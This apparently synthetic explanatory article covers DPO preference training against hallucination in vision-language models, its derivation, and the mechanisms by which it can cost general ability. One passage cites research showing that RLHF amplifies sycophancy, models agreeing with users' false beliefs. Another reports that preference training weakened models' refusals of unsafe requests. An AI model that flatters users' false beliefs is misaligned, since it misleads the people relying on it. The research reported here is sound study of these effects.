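# Preference Training Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models and Its Cost to General Ability

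## Vision-language models, hallucination and preference training

A vision-language model, which many papers call a multimodal large language model, is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. These models hallucinate, meaning they state things the image does not support, for example by describing an object that is not there. Since 2023, researchers have tried to reduce hallucination through preference training. Each training example pairs a better answer to a question about an image, called the chosen answer, with a worse answer to the same question, called the rejected answer. Preference training often reduces hallucination, but it can also make the model worse at tasks the pairs did not target, such as reading text in images, reasoning, or answering questions that involve no image. Researchers call this a capability loss or, borrowing a term from work on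 text-only models, an alignment tax.

### How the models work

A typical vision-language model has an image encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in much of the hallucination research, is a simple example. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the patch shows. The connector, a small neural network, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, then processes the image vectors and the question as one sequence and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the image, the question and the answer so far. The probability of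 a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, divide the training into three stages. Pretraining uses plain pairs of images and captions to fit the image vectors to the language model. Supervised fine-tuning uses varied, high-quality dialogues about images, and the model learns to follow instructions by training to reproduce the given answers token by token. Preference training comes last, though Yu and colleagues note that most multimodal models of the time skipped it.

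### Why a model describes a car that is not there

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, give an example in which LLaVA is shown a picture of a road with no car on it. Asked whether there is a car on the road, the model answers that one is driving along it. Wu and colleagues trace the error to the text on which the language model trained before it received any images. "Car" and "road" often occur together in that text, so the model is likely to mention a car when the subject is a road. The image vectors should outweigh this association, but they are sometimes too weak.

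Other hallucinations come from how the visual information reaches the language model. In another example, LLaVA correctly finds a sign on farmland but describes it as "no parking" when it means "no motor vehicles".

Hallucination was very common in the vision-language models of 2023. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked three models to describe 200 images in detail and had GPT-4 check each sentence against human annotations. Hallucinations appeared in about 37% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentences, 47% of MiniGPT-4's (an open 7-billion-parameter model, not a version of GPT-4) and 51% of InstructBLIP-13B's.

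Supervised fine-tuning corrects such errors only indirectly. It raises the probability of good answers but never shows the model a bad one, so it doesn't single out the word "car" as the mistake. Preference training does this by pairing an answer that mentions the car with one that doesn't, and making the second more likely relative to the first.

### From reward to the DPO loss

The older way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model trains to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well. Some notation is needed to state the goal exactly:

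- $x$ is the input, here an image together with a question, and $D$ is the collection of inputs in the training data.
- $y$ is an answer.
- $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ for input $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a number that is higher for better answers.
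- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets.

The objective is to find the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average, first over inputs and then over the answers that the model itself generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the model's own answers, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers. The objective therefore rewards good answers and penalizes moving away from the starting model, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty.

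Optimizing this objective with reinforcement learning takes a lot of memory, because four models must be loaded at once (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024). Rafailov and colleagues introduced a method, DPO, that reaches the same optimum with two models and no reinforcement learning (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). DPO turns the objective into an ordinary loss on preference pairs. Lambert derives that loss in four steps in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training.

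The first step finds the best possible model for a given reward. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each input, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(x,y)}\right],\qquad\text{where } g(x,y)=e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $g$, except that $g$ does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing $g$ by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y g(x,y)$, repairs that. The correction adds only a term in $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are equal, so the optimum is

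$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{g(x,y)}{Z(x)}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Suppose there are only two possible answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The better answer's probability rises to 73% with $\beta=1$, to only 52% with $\beta=10$, and to more than 99.99% with $\beta=0.1$.

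The formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to get $Z(x)$. The second step therefore turns it around and solves for the reward. Write $h^*=\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the log-ratio of an answer, which is positive if the best model makes the answer more likely than the reference model does. Then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[h^*(x,y)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

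The third step relates rewards to human choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF commonly assumes. In this model, a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both answers respond to the same input, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in the subtraction.

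Last, put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters), in place of $\pi^*$, and choose the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. The log-ratio becomes $h_\theta=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. For one pair, with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

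Training minimises the average of this over all pairs. The reward model has disappeared: the ratio of the two models' probabilities does its work.

In the empty-road example, the chosen answer is "No, there is not a car" and the rejected answer is "Yes, there is a car". Suppose the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −12 and −10, which makes the false answer about 7.4 times as likely as the true one. The model being trained starts out identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.693$. If training then moves its log-probabilities to −11 and −13, the log-ratios become $+1$ for the chosen answer and $-3$ for the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(1+3)=0.4$, and the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(0.4)\approx 0.513$.

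This result depends only on the gap of 4 between the log-ratios. If the log-probabilities had moved to −13 and −15 instead, the gap and the loss would be the same, but the chosen answer would be less likely than before training. This is called likelihood displacement, and it happens in practice. Lambert shows a run with Olmo, a 1-billion-parameter text model, in which the gap widens while the chosen answer's log-probability gradually falls.

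A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. In the same example, a gap of 4 already brings the loss down to 0.127 with $\beta=0.5$. With $\beta=0.1$, the gap would have to reach 20 for the same loss, so the model has an incentive to move much further from the reference model. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to new answers that the model generates during training. Standard DPO computes its ratios only on the answers in the dataset, so its loss does not measure drift on other inputs.

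There is no consensus on the value of $\beta$. Zhao and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 with six settings and found the fewest hallucinated sentences at 0.6 (51.4% on a subset of their test), compared with 57.2% at 0.3 and 56.7% at 1.0. This evidence is thin because their results for 0.5 and 0.8 are identical on all five measures, which looks like a copying error, and they used 0.1 for their final models, below every value they had tested. Wu and colleagues used 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

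### The datasets of 2023 and 2024

Five projects from these two years supplied most of the methods and data that later papers build on or use for comparison. The sizes are approximate, and the published counts differ for two of the datasets.

| Project | Model trained | Who supplied the preferences | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF (2023) | CLIP encoder with Vicuna | Human labellers | 10,000 labelled samples, plus 50,000 held-out examples |
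| HA-DPO (2023) | MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP-13B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | GPT-4, with human image annotations | 16,000 pairs on 2,000 images |
| RLHF-V (2023–24) | Muffin 13B | Human correctors | 1,400 samples (Yu and colleagues) or 5,733 (Xiao and colleagues) |
| POVID (2024) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GPT-4V, which wrote errors into good answers | 17,000 examples |
| RLAIF-V (2024) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, OmniLMM | Open models | 33,835 pairs (Xiao and colleagues) or 81,342 entries (Wu and colleagues) |

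LLaVA-RLHF was the first of them and the only one to use full reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues, who list it as Fact-RLHF, report that its developers gave the reward model factual information to calibrate its judgments and added a penalty for length.

For their method, HA-DPO, Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model describe images from Visual Genome, in which people have labelled objects, attributes and relationships in detail. GPT-4 compared each description with the labels and corrected the false statements. The original description became the rejected version and the corrected one became the chosen version. GPT-4 then rewrote both so that they would differ in accuracy but not in style. Wu and colleagues call HA-DPO the first multimodal DPO algorithm, but Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by Gunjal and colleagues that used only rejected answers.

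For RLHF-V, people corrected errors in a model's answers by hand, and the loss gave the corrected passages extra weight. Of the hallucinations in the data, 41% were about objects, 20% about positions and 17% about numbers. The two counts in the table probably describe different releases.

POVID's developers, among them two inventors of DPO, used answers from LLaVA's supervised fine-tuning data as the chosen ones and had GPT-4V insert plausible mistakes to make the rejected ones, so neither came from the model being trained. In RLAIF-V, the model being trained wrote the candidate answers. Each sentence of an answer was recast as a question about the image and scored by an open model, and the total scores determined which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The developers repeated this process as the model changed, which may explain why the counts differ so much.

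Cost largely explains the move from human to machine judgment. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) describes one human-ranked dataset that took 58 annotators and experts two months. Wu and colleagues estimate that their automatic editing costs $0.007 per entry plus a few seconds of computing, compared with roughly $0.30 for manual annotation. Companies soon began using DPO too. Nguyen and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the models whose developers used it.

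### The alignment tax

The concern that preference training reduces general ability predates these datasets and comes from work on text models. Xiao and colleagues credit the observation to Ouyang and colleagues, who in 2022 described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with human feedback. The training made the model fit human preferences better but lowered its performance on standard language tasks. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original pretraining data into the reinforcement learning stage.

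In the closing discussion of *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues left open how a model trained with DPO would behave on inputs unlike its training data.

Zhao and colleagues brought the concern to vision-language models within the year. Citing InstructGPT, they added a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss to guard against "potential performance regression", but they set its weight to zero for every model except MiniGPT-4. They reported that general ability improved, with a large gain for MiniGPT-4. That model had plenty of room to improve, since before training it answered "yes" to about 98% of questions about whether an object was in the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the strongest of the three models before training, scored lower afterward on both halves of the same test of general ability.

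By 2025 it had become normal to mention the risk and cite a source for it. Wu and colleagues write that earlier studies show preference learning may impair general understanding, and they cite two surveys from 2024. The survey by Xiao and colleagues has a section on the alignment tax, at least in its current revision, which covers work up to September 2025. But that section deals almost entirely with text models: lost performance on language tasks, conflicts between helpfulness and safety, and overconfidence. The other survey is a general review of the causes of hallucination in vision-language models, remedies for it, and benchmarks. Neither survey measures what preference training does to a vision-language model. Wu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for their claim than either survey. Ordinary DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered the model's score on a broad perception test by 9%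 while raising its score on a test of open-ended answers.

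## Why fitting a preference dataset can cost general ability

The DPO loss has no term for perception, reading or reasoning, so the drop in general ability that Wu and colleagues measured in LLaVA-1.5-7B must be a side effect of fitting the pairs. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen. Training can exaggerate a bias in the pairs. When preferences are near-certain, it can move the model far from the reference model whatever the value of $\beta$. It can also make the chosen answers less likely and change the answers to inputs that are not in the dataset. Most of the theory applies to any input, with or without an image, but almost all the experiments used text models, so the effects may differ in size in vision-language models.

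### How a bias in the pairs grows

The best possible model for a given reward multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a model writes long answers half the time and brief ones half the time, and annotators choose the long answer in 70% of the pairs that contain one of each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between the styles is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=\ln(7/3)=0.847$. Since the two styles start out equally likely, the optimal share of long answers is

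$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{0.847}{\beta}\right).$$

This is about 70% at $\beta=1$, 98.6% at $\beta=0.2$ and 99.98% at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=1$ the model reproduces the annotators' split. At the much smaller values of $\beta$ common in DPO, it almost never writes a brief answer, although annotators preferred brief answers in 30% of cases.

Whether this reduces ability depends on how style relates to correctness. Suppose that when the model is asked to read a value off a chart, 45% of its answers are brief and correct, 15% long and correct, 15% brief and wrong, and 25% long and wrong, so 60% are correct. If the preference for length carries over to this question, the optimal model's accuracy falls to 52% at $\beta=1$ and 37.5% at $\beta=0.1$. This happens even though no annotator favoured a wrong reading, because only 15 in every 40 long answers were correct to begin with.

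Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. Their subject is the tendency of text models to agree with a user's false belief, but the theorem holds for any bounded score $t(x,y)$ of an answer, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[t]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[t]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(t,\;e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

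The covariance is taken over the reference model's answers to the input $x$. Accuracy on a question falls exactly when correct answers have a lower average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than wrong ones. When $\beta$ is large, comparing the average rewards of correct and wrong answers is enough to tell whether accuracy will rise or fall. When $\beta$ is small, rare answers with very high rewards can dominate the result and even reverse its direction, so a training run with large $\beta$ can be a poor guide to one with small $\beta$.

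Shapira and colleagues add that a trait is barely amplified where the reference model is already confident, because the shift is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait's initial share. That protection depends heavily on $\beta$. With the same reward gap of 0.847, a style that starts at 1% of answers grows to only 2.3% at $\beta=1$ but to 98% at $\beta=0.1$.

A split of 70 to 30 can arise without anyone consciously preferring long answers. In *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues describe the preferences in a dataset as a mixture:

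$$p^{\text{obs}}=\Big(1-\sum_i\epsilon_i\Big)\,p^*+\sum_i\epsilon_i\,p^b_i.$$

Here $p^*$ is the probability that one answer beats another under the preference the developer wants to teach, $p^b_i$ is the same probability under the $i$-th bias, and $\epsilon_i$ is the share of the data that this bias affects. If two answers are equally accurate, $p^*$ is 50%. If a bias that always favours the longer answer affects 40% of the data, the longer answer wins $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times1=70\%$ of the time. If the bias affects only 10%, the longer answer wins 55% of the time, but its optimal share at $\beta=0.1$ is still 88%.

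The length bias can also reverse the target preference. If the target preference favours a brief, accurate answer over a long, inaccurate one 80% of the time, and the bias determines the outcome of more than 37.5% of such comparisons, the inaccurate answer is preferred in most of them.

Mixtures cause a further problem, because the Bradley–Terry model may be unable to represent them. With the same 40% bias, if three equally accurate answers differ in length, the longer answer wins 70% of the time in every pairing. But reward differences add in Bradley–Terry, so if the longest beats the middle one 70% of the time and the middle one beats the shortest 70% of the time, the longest should beat the shortest 84% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best compromise predicts 64% for each of the first two pairings and 76% for the longest against the shortest, which overstates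 that last preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger model cannot remove this kind of error. The result limits how well DPO can fit the preferences, but it does not directly concern other tasks.

These formulas all describe an optimum, but actual training stops before reaching it. Afzali and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a text model, on data with an artificial length bias in 30% or 50% of the pairs. After ordinary DPO, 57% of the model's answers were longer than the starting model's with the 30% bias, and 61% with the 50% bias, so neither version came close to always giving longer answers. With 150 test prompts, the difference between the two is about six answers, and the experiment had no comparison run without the added bias. Amplification is therefore proved for the optimum, but this experiment gives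 little idea of how large it is in an ordinary run.

### Near-certain preferences and the limits of beta

In the example with two styles, a developer could keep the balance by raising $\beta$. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this stops working when one answer always wins. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a preference of 100% only if the reward gap is infinite. The gap stays infinite when divided by any $\beta$, so the optimal model gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty was meant to be.

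Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but if 80% of annotators would prefer one answer and the dataset records a single verdict, the observed preference is 100%. For such a pair, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta = h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss falls with every increase in $\Delta$, so it has no minimum at any finite gap. With a larger $\beta$, the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ fades sooner as the gap grows, but it never changes sign. At $\beta=0.1$ and a gap of 20, the gradient is still 24% as strong as at $\Delta=0$.

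Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, IPO, which for each pair is proportional to

$$\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The IPO loss sets a target for the gap, 5 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1 at $\beta=0.5$, and penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. With two equally likely answers and a unanimous preference, the IPO optimum gives the preferred answer a probability of 62% at $\beta=1$ and 99.3% at $\beta=0.1$, while the DPO optimum gives it 100% at both.

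To test this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a model consisting of three adjustable probabilities. In the dataset, answer A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After 18,000 steps, DPO had moved nearly all the probability to A at every $\beta$ they tried, whereas IPO stayed close to the starting point when $\beta$ was large. They proved the overfitting for the exact optimum and demonstrated it in a toy model, but did not test a language model.

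They also suggest that RLHF suffers less from this problem because its separate reward model never fits the data perfectly, in part due to regularisation. The rewards therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

Hallucination datasets are probably closer to the unanimous case than datasets about tone or helpfulness. Anyone who checks the photograph of the empty road will reject the answer that mentions a car. In POVID, GPT-4V wrote errors into good answers, which makes the preference nearly certain by construction. But the two answers may also differ consistently in other ways. If one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, the first model's phrasing is also preferred every time, and the loss rewards both differences without limit. A shortcut feature is a surface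 trait like this phrasing that separates chosen from rejected answers but has no bearing on correctness.

### The chosen answer can become less likely

Likelihood displacement has more direct experimental support than the mechanisms above. Suppose that during training the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −10 to −14 and that of the rejected answer from −11 to −25. The log-ratios are then −4 and −14, a gap of 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss, which is the only measure training uses, improves from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(1)=0.313$. Yet the chosen answer has become $e^4$, or about 55, times less likely, and the rejected answer about 1.2 million times less likely. The probability both have lost has gone to answers outside the pair.

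Wills and colleagues note that this can happen even when the model fits the preferences perfectly. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes it partly to the logarithm in the loss. The loss depends on $\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)$, and a logarithm is steepest near zero. As the rejected answer becomes unlikely, reducing its probability lowers the loss more than raising the chosen answer's probability by the same amount. The phenomenon itself is well established, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works that report it.

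Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reduced the problem to a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three text models to give the chosen word, then trained each with DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

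| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Some words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | variants of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | variants of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
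| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

The falls in probability range from 0.21 to 0.96. Some are harmless, since a model that moves from "Yes" to "yes" still gives the same answer. Razin and colleagues call a fall catastrophic when probability moves to words with the opposite meaning. This happened when the chosen and rejected words meant similar things.

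Razin and colleagues' explanation starts from how a language model scores its next word. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and each word in the vocabulary also has a vector. A word scores highly when its vector and the hidden embedding point in similar directions. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The negative meaning the two words share largely cancels, and what is left may point toward "Yes". Their proof of which words gain relies on a simplification, which is to treat the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable.

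For longer answers they derive a similarity score, the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings the model produces along the chosen answer, $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. The researchers then trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. Training on higher-scoring sets lowered the chosen answers' probability more, and training on the lowest-scoring sets raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the decreases.

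Preference training can even weaken the behaviour it is meant to improve. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates did not drop. This is good evidence that pairs of similar answers caused the drop.

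But displacement is often benign. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved instruction following and benchmark results in many models where displacement probably occurred. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that some displacement is expected. If the reference model has already trained on the chosen answers, it produces answers much like them. The average log-ratio of the chosen answers is then roughly $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is zero at the start and becomes negative as soon as the model changes. In their tests on text models, answer quality first rose as the chosen answers became less likely and declined only later. Their argument should apply well to POVID, whose chosen answers come from LLaVA's own fine-tuning data.

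The two answers in a hallucination pair are often nearly identical, with only the false statements corrected, so displacement could explain why a vision-language model loses ability. *ACPO* (2026) claims that displacement suppresses correct visual details that both answers share. This is plausible, but the link to a measured fall on other tasks remains a conjecture. In Razin and colleagues' tests, the number of edits predicted displacement poorly, so near-copies are not necessarily the most harmful pairs.

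### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second source of displacement, which they call the squeezing effect. It occurs when training lowers the probability of an answer that was already unlikely. The model turns a score for each word into a probability, and training adjusts the scores. The table shows the effect in a four-word vocabulary, after one large training step that pushes down only one word's score.

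| Word | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| B | 6% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| C | 3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down word D, which started with a probability of only 1%, cuts word B's probability by more than half. Apart from the direct push on D, each word's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so A gains the most and takes probability from the other words. Pushing down A instead spreads its lost probability among the other words. If B is part of the chosen answer, DPO also pushes B up, and whether its probability rises or falls depends on which push is stronger.

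Ren and Sutherland prove the effect for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model, and then look for it in text models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many other answers. During DPO, almost all of these probabilities fell, including those of rephrasings of the chosen answers. The exception was the answer formed by picking the model's most likely next word at each step, whose average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). The most likely words need not form a good answer, and they suggest that this concentration of probability explains why some models begin to repeat themselves after preference training.

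*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a related mathematical account, in which pushing the model away from rejected answers makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

On this account, off-policy data are riskier than on-policy data because the model being trained would seldom have produced the rejected answers itself. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), uses this to explain why on-policy DPO often performs better. On-policy data can still cause harm when the two answers in a pair are too similar, which is a separate problem from the rejected answer being unlikely. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the models were trained on pairs they had generated themselves and still lost more than a quarter of their refusals.

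Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to vision-language models in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. The DPO gradient is proportional to $\beta(1-\sigma(\beta\Delta))$, so it shrinks as a pair becomes well separated. They argue that it shrinks too slowly for moderately easy pairs. When $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is between 0.8 and 0.99, the gradient keeps 1% to 20% of its maximum weight and continues to act on rejected answers that are already improbable.

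### Inputs the loss does not cover

A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions and answers. DPO constrains only the relative probabilities of the answers in the dataset, so the probabilities of other answers depend on chance and the structure of the network. Rafailov and colleagues give a minimal example with three possible answers to one prompt. The dataset contains two contradictory preferences, one for the first answer over the second and one for the second over the first. A model that splits its probability equally between these two answers minimises the DPO loss, but so does a model that always gives the third answer, which is not in the dataset. They prove that infinitely many such solutions exist whenever the dataset leaves certain directions unconstrained, as contradictory pairs do.

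The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but not whether training finds them. Training did find them in a small experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, who trained a simple recurrent network on one preference between two sequences of actions. Under DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, both sequences lost probability, while some sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share.

In a language model the changes elsewhere follow a pattern, because all inputs pass through the same weights. Ren and Sutherland approximate the effect of one training step on another input as

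$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u).$$

Here $x_u$ is the training input, $x_o$ is the other input and $\eta$ is the step size. $G$ gives the direction in which the loss pushes the word scores at $x_u$. $K$ measures how strongly a change at $x_u$ carries over to $x_o$, given the network's current weights, and $A$ converts the changed scores into changed log-probabilities. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, training on a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

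Language models show similar crosstalk. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on good answers alone, the answer to one training question also became more likely as a reply to a different question. They propose this as a cause of some hallucinations. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the term "semantic spillover" for this kind of effect when a DPO step changes the probabilities of related answers, and suggests it as another possible cause of likelihood displacement. The formula implies that training a vision-language model on photo descriptions will change how it reads charts to the extent that it processes the two similarly. The formula does not show whether the change will be for better or worse.

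Longer training can make these side effects worse. RLHF researchers call the resulting decline over-optimisation. The model's score on the learned reward keeps rising while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second, imperfect one to imitate it. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open whether the same thing happens without a reward model, and raised the possibility that a slight late drop in one of its results was an example.

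Rafailov and colleagues found that it does happen. They trained text models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses and seven values of $\beta$, with GPT-4 as the judge. As the models moved further from the reference model, quality rose and then fell. With small values of $\beta$, the best result often came after only a quarter of the first epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The results fit the curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF,

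$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $R$ is quality and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain.

Neither the DPO loss nor the model's accuracy at telling chosen from rejected answers was closely related to the quality of the summaries, so a developer who watches only these two numbers may miss the decline. Length played a part, since weaker models tied their implicit reward more closely to answer length, but correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation. These experiments judged only summaries, the task the models trained on. They show that DPO can make a model worse at that task, but they did not measure its effect on unrelated abilities.

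### When a preference signal helps elsewhere

Shared weights can spread improvements as well. If the pairs teach a model to trust the image over the word associations from its text training, it may also read signs and charts more carefully. The covariance formula gives the exact condition. Any model trained with DPO is the optimal model for its own implied reward, $r=\beta h_\theta$, for which $e^{r/\beta}=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $Z(x)=1$. On any question, trained or untrained, accuracy therefore changes by

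$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(t,\;\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

Accuracy on an untrained task rises if training has made correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones, among the answers the reference model would have given. What the model learns from the preference pairs must therefore also distinguish right answers from wrong ones on that task. Attention to the image would do this, but a preference for long descriptions would help only if long answers happened to be more accurate there. The network must also process the trained and untrained tasks similarly enough for what it learned to transfer, and the probability taken from rejected answers must go to good ones. Training must also stop before over-optimisation undoes the gain.

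The theory of how DPO generalises covers only part of this problem. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, prove that under specific conditions, a model trained for a finite number of steps can tell preferred from rejected answers on unseen data with high probability. The guarantee covers only comparing two given answers, which is easier than writing a good one, and it does not extend to tasks unrelated to the preference pairs.

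Some experiments support transfer. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported early evidence that DPO generalises to new inputs about as well as PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that DPO continued to move text models toward good behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution. Training against rejected answers hindered this at first but helped later, and the paper suggests that this may be why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

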